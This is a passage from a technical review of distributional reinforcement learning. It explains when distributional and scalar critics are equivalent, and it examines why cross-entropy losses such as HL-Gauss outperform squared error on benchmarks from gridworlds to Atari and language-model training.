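A table cannot generalize from one state to another. The simplest method that can is linear approximation, which describes each state and action by a list of numbers φ, called features, and predicts a weighted sum of them. After a transition, the scalar learner adjusts its weights θ by

θ ← θ + α[r + γθ·φ′ − θ·φ]φ

where φ′ holds the features of the next state and action. The distributional learner in Lyle and colleagues' theorem predicts cumulative probabilities. F(zᵢ) is the probability of a return of zᵢ or less, and each atom has its own row of weights in a matrix W, so that F = Wφ. The update is

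W ← W + α(F̂ − Wφ)φᵀ

where F̂ holds the cumulative probabilities of the projected target. This is a gradient step on the squared Cramér distance, which for evenly spaced atoms is the sum of the squared differences between two sets of cumulative probabilities, times the spacing.

These learners are expectation-equivalent too, because the mean is a linear function of the cumulative probabilities. With K atoms spaced one unit apart and a total probability of 1,

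mean = z_K − [F(z₁) + F(z₂) + … + F(z_{K−1})]

In the worked example, the updated cumulative probabilities are 0.5, 0.51 and 1, so the formula gives a mean of 2 − 1.01 = 0.99. An update changes the predictions for every state-action pair with overlapping features, but for each pair, it moves all the cumulative probabilities by the same multiple of their errors. The mean therefore moves by that multiple of its error, as it does for the scalar learner.

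The theorem requires evenly spaced atoms that cover the attainable returns, and both learners must use the same step size and start with equal averages. The initial probabilities must also sum to exactly 1 for every state and action, although some may be negative because a linear function can produce negative values. The theorem holds even if the features are too crude to represent the true values, in which case both learners make the same mistakes.

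Later work found that linear learners, like tabular ones, need no more data to learn the distribution than to learn the mean. Peng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, studied an update equivalent to the one above, except that it computes the last atom's probability as 1 minus the others, so the probabilities always sum to 1. The amount of data it needs matches the best known results for scalar learning with a constant step size. *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) adds a variance-reduction step that closes the remaining gap to the theoretical minimum.

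### Where the equivalence breaks

The equivalence can fail even in a table if the learner takes its gradient with respect to the probabilities of the atoms instead of the cumulative probabilities. In the worked example, a gradient step of size 0.05 on the cumulative probabilities reproduces the blended result, with a mean of 0.99. The same step on the individual probabilities gives 0.51, 0.01 and 0.5, which total 1.02. Their weighted sum is 1.01, so the estimate rises even though the target is lower. Dividing by the total brings the estimate to 0.9902, slightly above the scalar learner's 0.99.

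In Lyle and colleagues' own counterexample, the prediction puts probability one third on each of 0, 1 and 2, and the target puts one half on each of 0 and 2. Both have a mean of 1, so the scalar learner doesn't change its estimate. A gradient step on the probabilities lowers only the probability of 1, which lowers the estimated mean. In other cases, this kind of update can make probabilities negative.

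Nonlinear outputs break the equivalence for a different reason. Lyle and colleagues constructed a learner with atoms at −1, 0 and 1 that computes two cumulative probabilities by passing weighted features through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. It starts with probability one third on each atom, and the target is a guaranteed return of 0. Both means are 0, so a scalar learner would not change its estimate. The two cumulative probabilities are each wrong by one third, in opposite directions. In the linear case they would move by equal amounts, leaving the mean unchanged. In this learner, the second depends on a feature twice as large as the first does, so one gradient step moves the input to its sigmoid four times as far. The new probabilities on the atoms are about 0.32, 0.41 and 0.27, which lowers the mean to about −0.05.

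C51 also has a nonlinear output, because softmax makes each probability depend on the scores of all the atoms. The earlier example of a C51 update, which moved a prediction's mean slightly below the correct value of 0.9, would give the same result in a table. The equivalence proofs also don't cover C51's cross-entropy loss. *Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Kastner, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier theory had replaced this kind of loss with the Cramér distance because it is easier to analyse.

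None of these differences is an advantage in itself. In both of Lyle and colleagues' counterexamples, the estimated mean already matched the target's mean before the distributional update moved it away.

### Gridworld, CartPole and Acrobot

Lyle and colleagues then checked the theory on small problems. The first was a 12-by-12 gridworld, where an agent has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. They compared Q-learning with two distributional versions, one with gradients on cumulative probabilities and the other with gradients on individual probabilities. All three started with the same predictions and random seeds. The cumulative version performed identically to Q-learning. The other version did better on some seeds and worse on others, with little overall difference.

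The learner with gradients on individual probabilities did worse in a chain of three states with more frequent rewards. Over five runs, it began about as well as the others but settled on poor routes more often. Its predictions also stopped being valid distributions, with negative probabilities and totals other than 1. The version with gradients on cumulative probabilities kept valid distributions and matched Q-learning's average performance.

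For linear approximation they used two of the classic control tasks, CartPole (the pole-balancing task) and Acrobot. They compared simplified, linear versions of three agents:

| Agent | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | expected return | squared error |
| C51 | softmax probabilities | cross-entropy |
| S51 | linear probabilities | squared Cramér distance |

S51 comes from *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019). Lyle and colleagues ran it with both kinds of gradient. All the agents had a replay buffer and a target network, and each used the step size that worked best for it. The features were combinations of cosine waves. A setting called the order determines how many features there are, and on CartPole, order 1 gives 15 and order 4 gives 624.

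With order 4, which is more than enough to approximate the values well, DQN learned faster than C51 and the cumulative version of S51. The version of S51 with gradients on individual probabilities was far behind. The differences were larger on Acrobot. With fewer features, the distributional agents did poorly, while DQN could still perform both tasks with order 2.

According to the theorem, the cumulative version of S51 should have matched DQN at every order. Lyle and colleagues attributed the gap to their initialization of S51, which did not make its probabilities sum to 1. That is plausible, but they did not report a run with corrected initialization. The analysis by Peng and colleagues suggests that the other version also did poorly because it used gradients on individual probabilities. With these gradients, some combinations of weights learn much more slowly than others, and this imbalance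 grows with the square of the number of atoms.

The theorem does not cover C51, which uses a softmax and a cross-entropy loss. C51 could therefore have outperformed DQN, but with fixed features it did not. Two control tasks are too few to generalize from, however, and Lyle and colleagues cite work by Imani and White (2018) in which a distributional loss improved accuracy in ordinary regression even with fixed features.

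### The same tasks with neural networks

Next, the researchers replaced the fixed features with a two-layer neural network that learned its own. DQN often diverged on CartPole with plain gradient descent, so they switched all the agents to Adam and again chose the best learning rate for each. This time C51 generally did better than DQN, although both eventually reached the same score. S51 lagged behind the others on CartPole and scored far below them on Acrobot.

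Lyle and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in the network's earlier layers, together with the softmax. The reversal between fixed and learned features supports the claim about earlier layers, though the optimizer also changed, which complicates the comparison. The evidence for the softmax's role is the comparison between C51 and S51, but they also differ in their loss, so either could be responsible. Acrobot is also a fragile example, because C51's critic lowered DQN's performance there in Obando-Ceron and Castro's tests.

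S51 predicts the same kind of distribution as C51, over the same kind of atoms, but it did worse than an agent that predicts only the average. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that a neural network benefits from any prediction of the return distribution. How an agent represents the distribution and trains on it evidently matters a great deal.

The experiments don't show whether distributional training regularizes a network or whether the additional predictions act as extra tasks that improve its features, and Lyle and colleagues described both possibilities as largely unexamined. Their proofs do not extend to quantile methods, whose updates do not preserve the mean in this way. In *The Statistical Benefits Of Quantile Temporal-difference Learning For Value Estimation*, Rowland, Tang and Lyle (2023) found that quantile learning can estimate average returns better than ordinary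 temporal-difference learning, even when the estimates are stored in a table.

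## The training loss and easier optimization

Training a critic by classification on scalar targets alone can separate the effect of C51's classification loss from that of its return distribution. If such a critic achieves as high an average return as C51, the gain does not depend on modelling the return distribution. *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses* (Imani and White, 2018) introduced a suitable loss for ordinary regression, and *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) tested it in reinforcement learning.

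### One-hot, two-hot and HL-Gauss targets

Like C51, these critics output softmax probabilities on a fixed grid, but they use a different target. They compute DQN's scalar target, y = r + γ max Q(x′,a′), and convert it into probabilities.

A one-hot target puts all the probability on the grid value nearest to y. The rounding changes y by up to half the grid spacing, and bootstrapping carries these errors into later targets. A two-hot target splits the probability between the two grid values on either side of y, in the same proportions as C51's projection, so its mean is exactly y.

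HL-Gauss, short for histogram loss with a Gaussian target, places a bell curve with standard deviation σ over y. Each grid value is the centre of a bin of width w, and the bin receives the area under the curve inside it:

mᵢ = [Φ((zᵢ + w/2 − y)/σ) − Φ((zᵢ − w/2 − y)/σ)] / C

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C makes the probabilities sum to one. The designer chooses σ, which is the same for every state and action.

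The earlier three-atom example, with atoms at 0, 1 and 2, had a scalar target of 0.9. With σ = 0.75, the four targets are:

| Target | Return 0 | Return 1 | Return 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-hot | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.279 | 0.516 | 0.205 | 0.926 |
| C51 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The HL-Gauss mean is slightly too high because this tiny grid cuts off more of the curve's left tail than its right. On a longer grid the mean would be almost exactly 0.9.

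C51's target has two peaks because the next state leads to a return of 0 or 2 with equal probability. If the next state always led to a return of 1, the scalar target would still be 0.9 and the first three rows would stay the same, but C51's target would become 0.1, 0.9 and 0, which is the two-hot target. Two-hot training is therefore C51 without the spread of returns. HL-Gauss replaces that spread with a Gaussian of fixed width, whose width carries no information about the environment.

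### How cross-entropy limits the gradient

Imani and White argued that the histogram loss is easier to minimize because its gradients stay small. Suppose a scalar critic computes its prediction as f = w·φ, where φ is the output of the last hidden layer. The gradient of half the squared error, ½(f − y)², is the error f − y times the gradient of f. If the gradient of f with respect to the earlier layers has length at most l, then

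‖gradient‖ ≤ (l + ‖φ‖) |f − y|

The histogram critic has a separate weight vector wᵢ for each bin and computes the score wᵢ·φ. As with C51, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to score i is pᵢ − mᵢ, the predicted probability minus the target one. By the chain rule, the gradient for wᵢ is (pᵢ − mᵢ)φ, and the gradient for the earlier layers is the sum of (pᵢ − mᵢ) times the gradient of each score. Adding up the lengths gives

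‖gradient‖ ≤ (l + ‖φ‖) Σ|pᵢ − mᵢ|

where l now limits the gradient of every score. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the sum of their differences is at most 2, and it reaches 2 only when they don't overlap at all.

With bins one unit wide, σ = 0.75, and a prediction that has the same bell shape as the target but is in the wrong place, increasing the prediction's error from 5 to 50 raises the last factor from 5 to 50 for squared error, but only from 1.998 to 2 for the histogram loss. A single transition with a very large error can therefore dominate an update under squared error, but not under the histogram loss. Imani and White connected this to a theorem by Hardt, Recht and Singer, in which a smaller limit on the gradient gives a better guarantee of performance on new data.

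The argument has gaps. The limits depend on l and ‖φ‖, which can differ between the two networks. Adam also divides each gradient by its recent size, so uniformly smaller gradients help little on their own. And the Huber loss, like cross-entropy, stops its gradient from growing with large errors, yet Obando-Ceron and Castro got better results from squared error when they trained DQN with Adam.

### Tests on ordinary regression

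Imani, Luedemann and colleagues tested this explanation against several others in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (2024). Regression has no bootstrapping or exploration, so any gain must come from the loss or the network's output. They used four datasets, on tasks such as predicting a song's release year or the position of a CT image in the body, and changed only each network's output layer and loss. The histogram methods had 100 bins. The table gives the mean absolute error on new CT images.

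| Training method | Error |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.176 |
| Absolute error | 0.162 |
| Mixture of normal distributions | 0.153 |
| Squared error with clipped gradients | 0.148 |
| Squared error on the mean of a softmax | 0.122 |
| One-hot | 0.335 |
| Two-hot | 0.103 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.098 |

The mixture network also learns a full distribution but did much worse than HL-Gauss, so predicting a distribution was not enough. Clipping directly limits the size of the gradient, but it closed only about a third of the gap between squared error and HL-Gauss.

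**Bias.** Imani and colleagues proved that discretization shifts the HL-Gauss mean by at most half a bin width, provided the bell curve fits inside the grid. The shift is usually far smaller. One-hot targets have a much larger rounding error. This explains most of their poor result here, since two-hot targets remove that error and nearly match HL-Gauss. HL-Gauss still had a slightly lower error than two-hot on all four datasets. Imani and colleagues also found no trade-off between bias and overfitting. Extra bins did not make HL-Gauss overfit, and changing σ raised or lowered the training and test errors together.

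Predicting a whole histogram might force the hidden layers to learn better features. To check, Imani and colleagues trained one network with squared error and another with HL-Gauss, a histogram loss. They then froze each network's hidden layers and retrained only the last layer with the other loss. Networks retrained with squared error did far worse on the HL-Gauss features (2.537) than networks trained with squared error throughout (0.176). Starting from the HL-Gauss features and training all the layers with squared error did not help either. Training a squared-error network to also predict the histogram or higher moments of the target brought no substantial gain.

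With frozen random features, training with HL-Gauss gave an error of 2.727, and training with squared error gave 9.305. Imani and colleagues took this as strong evidence that features do not explain the gain. However, HL-Gauss may have won partly because it could fit more functions. A scalar output can only form a weighted sum of the frozen features, while the mean of a softmax is a nonlinear function of 100 such sums.

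**Smoothness.** During training, the researchers recorded the length of the gradient divided by how far the loss was above its minimum. Without this division, multiplying a loss by a small constant would make it look smoother. The gradients fluctuated widely with squared error and were steadier with HL-Gauss, which also reduced error faster in the first few epochs. One-hot training was about as steady as HL-Gauss, despite its poor final error. Starting with a large σ and shrinking it during training also improved somewhat on a small fixed σ, which suggests that blurring the targets helps early in training.

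Replacing some training targets with random values reduced accuracy less with HL-Gauss than with squared error, but more than with absolute error. On the original data, absolute error did worse than HL-Gauss on three of the four datasets, so resistance to outliers cannot explain the whole gain.

When the input changed slightly, the predictions of networks trained with HL-Gauss changed less than those of networks trained with squared or absolute error. In classification, such insensitivity often accompanies good performance on new data, but the experiment does not show which causes which.

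Imani and colleagues concluded that the gain comes mainly from easier optimization and partly from the softmax, not from the extra information in a distribution. They called their results on optimization "still preliminary". They had chosen the network, step size and training length to suit squared error, so these choices did not favour HL-Gauss.

A simpler experiment supports their conclusion. They fitted sine waves of different frequencies and average heights, trying a wide range of step sizes for each loss. Fitting high-frequency waves took much longer with squared error than with HL-Gauss. Raising the average height to 10 slowed fitting further with squared error but did not affect HL-Gauss. Value functions can also be far from zero and change sharply between similar states.

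However, the benefit depended on the network. In forecasts of the oil temperature in electrical transformers, HL-Gauss reduced the squared error of one type of recurrent network on all four datasets, but increased the error of a linear model on all four, in one case from 0.07 to 0.38. This fits the idea that HL-Gauss helps when optimization is difficult. Similarly, Lyle and colleagues found that C51 beat DQN only when the features were learned.

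The advantage of HL-Gauss also depends on how error is measured. On the CT images, it had a much lower mean absolute error than squared-error training but a similar root mean squared error (0.274 against 0.267). Imani and colleagues also trained networks to predict the returns of a trained Rainbow agent on 55 Atari games, and the advantage of HL-Gauss was again clearer in absolute error. In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation that fits this pattern. They prove that absolute error is a better guide than squared error to how far a learned policy falls short of the best one, and that cross-entropy losses align better with absolute error. In their experiments, cross-entropy could beat squared error even with linear approximation, where difficult optimization in deep layers cannot explain the result.

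### HL-Gauss against C51 on Atari

Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames with squared error, two-hot targets, HL-Gauss or C51's loss. They used five seeds per game, sticky actions, and Adam for every agent, which avoids the weak baseline of the earliest comparisons. HL-Gauss had the highest interquartile mean, followed by C51, squared error and two-hot. HL-Gauss outscored squared error on about three quarters of the games, and by at least 10% on half of them.

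HL-Gauss does not model the return distribution, yet it did better than C51. Farebrother and colleagues concluded that the loss is probably more important to C51's success than the distribution.

Cross-entropy alone was not enough in these experiments, because two-hot training did worse than squared error. Two-hot and C51 used the same 51 grid values, cross-entropy loss and learning rate, and differed only in whether the target kept the spread of returns. C51 did better, so the spread helped. HL-Gauss did better still with an artificial spread, so the benefit may simply come from the target covering several neighbouring bins.

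C51 and two-hot used a learning rate four times that of the squared-error agent. This difference could affect their comparison with DQN, but it does not affect their comparison with each other.

The researchers then repeated the comparison offline, using a tenth of a DQN agent's recorded experience in 17 games. They added a penalty from conservative Q-learning that discourages high values for actions missing from the data. HL-Gauss again came first and C51 second. The squared-error agent got worse with prolonged training, while the HL-Gauss and C51 agents generally did not. As in the earlier offline comparisons, better exploration cannot explain this result.

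### Larger networks

Value-based agents often get worse as their networks grow, and Farebrother and colleagues found that HL-Gauss reduced this problem. In a test on 20 Atari games, they replaced one layer of the network with a mixture of one to eight copies, called experts. HL-Gauss scored about 30% higher than squared error regardless of the number of experts, so in this test it raised performance but did not improve how performance changed with network size.

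Network size affected performance differently under the two losses when one agent had to learn 63 variants of Asteroids. With squared error, performance fell sharply in networks larger than ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers. With HL-Gauss, it improved slightly, up to a network with 44 million weights. In an offline test, a single network learned to play 40 Atari games from recorded data. HL-Gauss beat the best earlier result, from C51, by about 45%, and its lead over squared error grew with network size. However, each configuration in that test used only one random seed.

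Outside Atari, a 60-million-weight transformer that controlled a simulated robot arm reached 67% higher peak performance with HL-Gauss than with squared error. In chess, transformers trained to reproduce the move evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish solved more puzzles with HL-Gauss than with one-hot training. The chess networks learned from fixed targets, so this gain, like the regression results, did not depend on bootstrapping.

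### Softmax, blur and noise

HL-Gauss changes both the output and the loss of a scalar critic. To separate these changes, Farebrother and colleagues kept the softmax output but trained its average with squared error. This critic did no better than an ordinary scalar critic, online or offline. Its softmax still kept every Q-value within the range of the grid, so restricting the values was not enough to produce HL-Gauss's gain.

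The same change accounted for roughly two thirds of the gain on the CT images, though with considerable variation between runs. Why it failed on Atari is unclear, but the gradient suggests one possible reason. With squared error, the gradient for score i is proportional to

(Q − y) pᵢ (zᵢ − Q)

Suppose the network puts nearly all its probability on one wrong grid value. Then zᵢ − Q is close to zero for that value and pᵢ is close to zero for the others, so the scores hardly move even if the error is large. The cross-entropy gradient, pᵢ − mᵢ, is still large.

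Farebrother and colleagues next varied the amount of blur on 13 games, using 21, 51, 101 and 201 bins and σ between a quarter of a bin width and two bin widths. Many settings beat two-hot. The best σ, measured in units of return, seemed not to depend on the number of bins. This suggests that HL-Gauss helps the network generalize between nearby returns. If blurring only prevented the network from becoming too confident in a single bin, the best amount of blur should depend on how many bins it covers.

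They also tested resistance to noise by adding a random amount between 0 and η to every reward in an offline dataset, with η up to 1. As η grew, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error. But this noise is never negative, so it also raises the average reward. With η = 1 and γ = 0.99, it adds about 50 to the expected return of a long episode. Squared error also had trouble with large targets in the sine-wave experiment, so this test does not isolate the effect of noise.

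With sticky actions turned off to make the games deterministic, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally well across 60 games, and both outperformed C51. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the optimization argument, because the limits on the gradient are the same whether or not the game is random. Gradient size may matter mainly when random outcomes make the targets noisy. The result also casts doubt on C51's original lead over DQN, which Bellemare and colleagues measured on deterministic games against an agent trained with RMSProp.

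Farebrother and colleagues credited HL-Gauss with handling noise and changing targets better and with producing more useful features. They did not claim that any one of these explains the whole gain.

### A test where the distribution adds no information

*Start Classifying* (2026) compares the same losses for training language models. A model writes a solution to a mathematics problem and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. While the model writes, a critic predicts the expected reward, which is the probability of success. As with the two-return Bernoulli algorithm, a distributional critic has nothing to learn beyond this probability.

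The training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the model using the difference between the actual reward and the critic's prediction. Suppose a partial solution leads to a correct answer one time in ten, but the critic predicts 0.3. A failed attempt then counts as −0.3 instead of −0.1, and a success as 0.7 instead of 0.9. PPO therefore penalizes failures too strongly and reinforces successes too weakly.

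The table gives results for a model with 7 billion weights, averaged over five sets of competition problems. Each model made 256 attempts at every problem.

| Critic training | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| Two outcomes, cross-entropy | 15.5% | 45.7% |
| One-hot | 14.9% | 43.6% |
| Two-hot | 17.6% | 45.0% |
| HL-Gauss | 18.7% | 48.1% |

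HL-Gauss did best on both measures, and its predictions of success were more accurate. Only the critic's output and loss had changed. A smaller model of a different generation also improved, from 15.3% to 17.2% correct. These results are good evidence that training by classification can help even when it adds no information about the return.

The differences among the classification losses are less certain. In the setting that *Start Classifying* describes, the critic's targets are all 0 or 1, so one-hot and two-hot encodings should be nearly identical. Yet critics trained with these two encodings differ by 2.7 percentage points in correct attempts, more than twice the gap between two-hot and HL-Gauss, so some of the ordering may be chance.

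*Start Classifying* also points out that, for a single example, a scalar output can pass only one gradient direction back to the hidden layers, scaled by the error, while an output with many bins can combine many directions. But one-hot critics also have this advantage, and they made fewer correct attempts than the squared-error critic.

### What "smoother" means

Researchers who say that cross-entropy gives a smoother optimization problem can mean different things by "smoother". Sun, Jiang and Kong (2022), in *How Does Value Distribution in Distributional Reinforcement Learning Help Optimization?*, focus on the size of the gradients and how quickly they change. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025), in *XQC*, focus on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes in each direction.

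| Meaning | Theory for squared error | Theory for cross-entropy | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gradients | Grow with the error | Limited | Imani and colleagues; Sun and colleagues |
| Gradients that change slowly | Limit depends on the features | Limit depends on the features and number of bins | Palenicek and colleagues, through the largest curvature |
| Similar curvature in all directions | No general limit | Limited under extra assumptions | Palenicek and colleagues |

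The blur in HL-Gauss is a different kind of smoothing, since it applies to the target and not to the loss.

Sun and colleagues analysed a critic that applies a softmax to linear scores. They proved that if the critic has k bins and its features have length at most l, the gradient has length at most kl. For C51's 51 bins, this limit is 51l, which is lower than the limit for squared error only when the error exceeds 51. Imani and White's calculation gives a much tighter limit of 2l for the same critic. Sun and colleagues also proved that replacing one of n training examples changes the expected loss after T steps by at most 4kT/n, if the steps are small enough.

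Another of their theorems concerns how many steps training takes to bring the average gradient below a small threshold τ. The number can be proportional to 1/τ² for a spread-out target, compared with 1/τ⁴ for a target concentrated at the mean. For τ = 0.1, these are 100 and 10,000, up to constants. The faster rate requires the critic to approximate the spread of returns closely enough, and Sun and colleagues did not measure whether it did. The theorem uses cross-entropy for both targets, so it does not compare cross-entropy with squared error. It does support spread-out targets over concentrated ones, which fits the advantage of HL-Gauss over one-hot.

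Sun and colleagues measured gradients on eight simulated robot tasks, with five seeds each. Critics based on C51 and IQN both had much smaller gradients than a scalar critic on every task. The IQN critic also achieved higher returns on all eight, but the C51 critic did worse than the scalar one on three (Humanoid, Walker2d and Reacher). They suggested that C51 approximated the returns poorly on those tasks. An earlier analysis, *Interpreting Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), found that a distributional agent had the smallest gradients on the Ant task but by far the worst final performance, and observed that stability "seems to be uncorrelated" with performance. Small gradients are therefore a poor predictor of which critic will achieve higher returns.

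Palenicek and colleagues measured curvature more directly, mainly through the condition number, which is the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least. If the loss curves 100 times more sharply in one direction than in another, a step small enough for the sharp direction makes little progress in the flat one. They trained critics on Dog-trot with all 12 combinations of loss (cross-entropy or squared error), normalization for the layers (three choices), and weight rescaling (on or off). For each combination, they ran five seeds and estimated the curvature at 20 points during training.

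Cross-entropy gave much lower condition numbers than squared error, and combinations with lower condition numbers tended to earn higher returns. This is the best direct evidence that cross-entropy makes a critic easier to optimize, but it comes from a single task, and normalization also had a large effect on both curvature and returns. The cross-entropy critics used C51's targets, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the loss from the effect of learning the return distribution. Palenicek and colleagues proved a limit on the condition number for cross-entropy, but the proof relies on a strong penalty on large weights that their agents did not need.

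### Learning the range of the grid

HL-Gauss, like C51, requires the designer to choose the range of returns in advance. A narrow range cuts off large targets, while a wide one makes each bin cover many different returns.

Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, used a result from Imani and colleagues to show why a narrow range is better when the targets fit. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount by which the cross-entropy exceeds its minimum, and let M be the largest absolute value in the range. Then

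(difference between the two means)² ≤ 4M² × min(D/2, 1 − e⁻ᴰ)

If D = 0.01 and the range is −10 to 10, the means differ by at most about 1.4. If the range is −100 to 100, they differ by at most about 14. These are worst cases, and the actual errors may be much smaller.

Their algorithm, DySEL, learns both ends of the range during training. It penalizes a wide range but requires nearly all of each target's bell curve to fit inside. Without the penalty, the range grew without limit, because a network can reduce cross-entropy to zero by making the bins so wide that every target falls into the same one. The range could also become too narrow without the requirement, as it did on a task where a simulated cheetah runs.

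Chang and colleagues compared DySEL with HL-Gauss on a fixed range from −100 to 100, and with TD3, a standard actor-critic agent trained with squared error, on 11 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. DySEL matched fixed-range HL-Gauss on most tasks and did much better on some humanoid tasks. HL-Gauss improved on Humanoid-run when they gave it the final range that DySEL had learned. On Fish-swim and Humanoid-stand, where the best range widened during training, DySEL did as well or better. A poor fixed range can therefore make the benefit of classification look smaller than it is.

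On two tasks, turning an object with a robotic finger and making a one-legged robot stand, neither HL-Gauss nor DySEL improved on TD3. Chang and colleagues suspected that the cross-entropy loss itself was the cause, since both methods had the same difficulty. But HL-Gauss improved on the finger task when they gave it DySEL's final range, so the range was at least part of the problem there.

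## Representation learning and the ability to keep learning

To reach its lowest possible loss, a distributional critic must distinguish two states with different return distributions even when their average returns are equal, whereas a scalar critic need not. A common explanation for the success of distributional agents is that this extra requirement gives them better features (more useful outputs from the hidden layers). On this account, predicting the distribution is an auxiliary task, which helps mainly by training the layers it shares with the agent's main task. Bellemare and colleagues' 2017 conjecture about richer predictions was an early version of this idea.

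### Two states with the same average

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) illustrates the account with a banana and a lemon that have the same expected reward but different reward distributions. Suppose the banana always gives a return of 1, while the lemon gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. A scalar critic can predict 1 for both fruits from a single feature, "yellow". If the agent later learns to make banana smoothies and the banana's return rises to 2, training on bananas will also raise the prediction for lemons.

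A distributional critic needs more than this feature, because its last layer gives the same output whenever the features are the same. If "yellow" is all it has, its best shared prediction is the average of the two distributions:

| | Return 0 | Return 1 | Return 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana target | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lemon target | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best shared prediction | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Prediction minus banana target | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
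| Prediction minus lemon target | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The last two rows are the cross-entropy gradients for the three scores. They are exact opposites, so they cancel in the last layer, but in the hidden layers they push the features of the two fruits apart. Once the features differ, the critic can raise its prediction for bananas with little effect on its prediction for lemons. The scalar critic's average error is zero for both fruits, so it does not push their features apart in this way.

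Separating states can also slow learning. If both fruits had become more valuable, the critic with the single feature "yellow" would have learned faster, because every banana would also have raised its value estimate for lemons. The representation-learning explanation also requires hidden layers that can change, which fits Lyle and colleagues' finding that C51 beat DQN only when the network learned its own features.

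The explanation claims both that these agents learn better features and that predicting the return distribution causes the improvement. HL-Gauss helps to separate the two claims. Its target depends only on the average return, which is the same for the banana and the lemon, so training on these targets does not push their features apart. If HL-Gauss still produces better features than squared error, predicting the return distribution cannot be the reason.

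### How extra predictions shape features

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analysed a simplified model of how extra predictions change an agent's features. They began with a table of values V for a fixed policy. P is the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and R lists the expected rewards. With very small steps, bootstrapped learning follows

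dV/dt = R + γPV − V

The error in V shrinks at different speeds for different patterns across the states. If a pattern is an eigenvector of P, meaning that P only multiplies it by a number λ, that part of the error shrinks as exp(−(1 − γλ)t). Consider two states in which the agent stays put with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Equal errors in the two states have λ = 1, and equal and opposite errors have λ = 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the first pattern has fallen to 37% by t = 10, and the second to 6%. The errors that last longest therefore reflect which states lead to which, even in an environment with no rewards.

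This information may never reach the features of a network that makes one prediction. Such a network computes V = Φw, where Φ holds the features of every state and w holds the output weights. When rewards are rare, the agent can predict values near zero by shrinking w. The features then stop changing, because w multiplies their update.

Many predictions from the same features can prevent this. Lyle and Rowland gave each prediction its own random output weights and held those weights fixed. As the number of predictions grows, the effects of the random weights average out and, with suitable scaling, the features follow

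dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ

where I is the identity matrix. This is the equation for the table without the reward term, so the features align with the same slow patterns and come to encode how the states connect.

They also shrink toward zero. In the theory, an agent can avoid this by predicting the returns from many randomly generated reward functions. Lyle and Rowland added such predictions to Double DQN, and the agent generally did well on Atari games with rare rewards, notably Montezuma's Revenge. An agent can therefore benefit from extra predictions that give it no information about the distribution of its own return.

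The theory describes a setting quite different from C51's. It assumes a fixed policy, a linear output layer, expected updates instead of random samples, and far more predictions than features. In a game with six actions, C51 makes 306 predictions from 512 features. C51 also trains its output weights, and when Lyle and Rowland allowed this in a small test, the features no longer developed as the theory predicted.

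The theory also covers only predictions of average returns, each for a different reward function, policy or discount factor. Lyle and Rowland left other kinds of prediction to future work and included QR-DQN only as an experimental comparison. Predicting a variety of average returns doesn't guarantee richer features either. In their model, predicting the values of several policies had the same effect on the features as predicting the value of one averaged policy, unless the output weights for each policy started out in separate subspaces.

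### Losing the ability to learn

Bootstrapped targets change as the critic learns and as the policy improves, so features that suit the current targets may not suit later ones. A network trained for a long time on early targets can become slow to fit new ones, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Typical symptoms are hidden units that output zero for almost every input, which stops their weights from changing, and features that become nearly identical.

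*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) attributes the problem to shifting data and bootstrapped targets, which act through two mechanisms. One is a steady decline in the size of the gradients. The other is a collapse in the rank of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records, for each pair of inputs, how far a training step on one input moves the prediction for the other. If a critic has only the feature "yellow" and can change only its output weight, every entry for the banana and the lemon is the same, so any step moves both predictions equally. This matrix has rank 1, and the critic would need rank 2 to fit the two fruits independently. According to the theory, a network could therefore start training able to distinguish the fruits and later lose that ability.

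On this view, improving the critic might require only a loss that does less damage to the network as the targets change, not more information about returns.

### Linear probes, growing targets and SARSA

Farebrother and colleagues ran three experiments on features and moving targets. They noted that it was still unknown whether C51's better representations came from learning the distribution or from the cross-entropy loss.

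Their first experiment tested the features directly. They took networks trained on Atari for 200 million frames, froze the layers up to the last hidden layer, and trained a new linear output layer to play from scratch. Agents played better with features learned using cross-entropy than with those learned using squared error, and HL-Gauss features did best. This is good evidence that the losses produce different features, and it counts against the idea that learning better features requires predicting the return distribution.

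This is weaker evidence that better features caused the original gain, because each network learned from games its own agent played. The HL-Gauss agent played better, so it may have seen more of each game, and its better features could partly be a result of better play. In ordinary regression, where every network sees the same data, Imani and colleagues found no such benefit from HL-Gauss features. Farebrother and colleagues took the contrast to mean that cross-entropy helps features particularly in bootstrapped learning.

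The second experiment removed reinforcement learning and kept only the moving targets. A network received images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and had to predict

y = sin(10⁵ f(x)) + b

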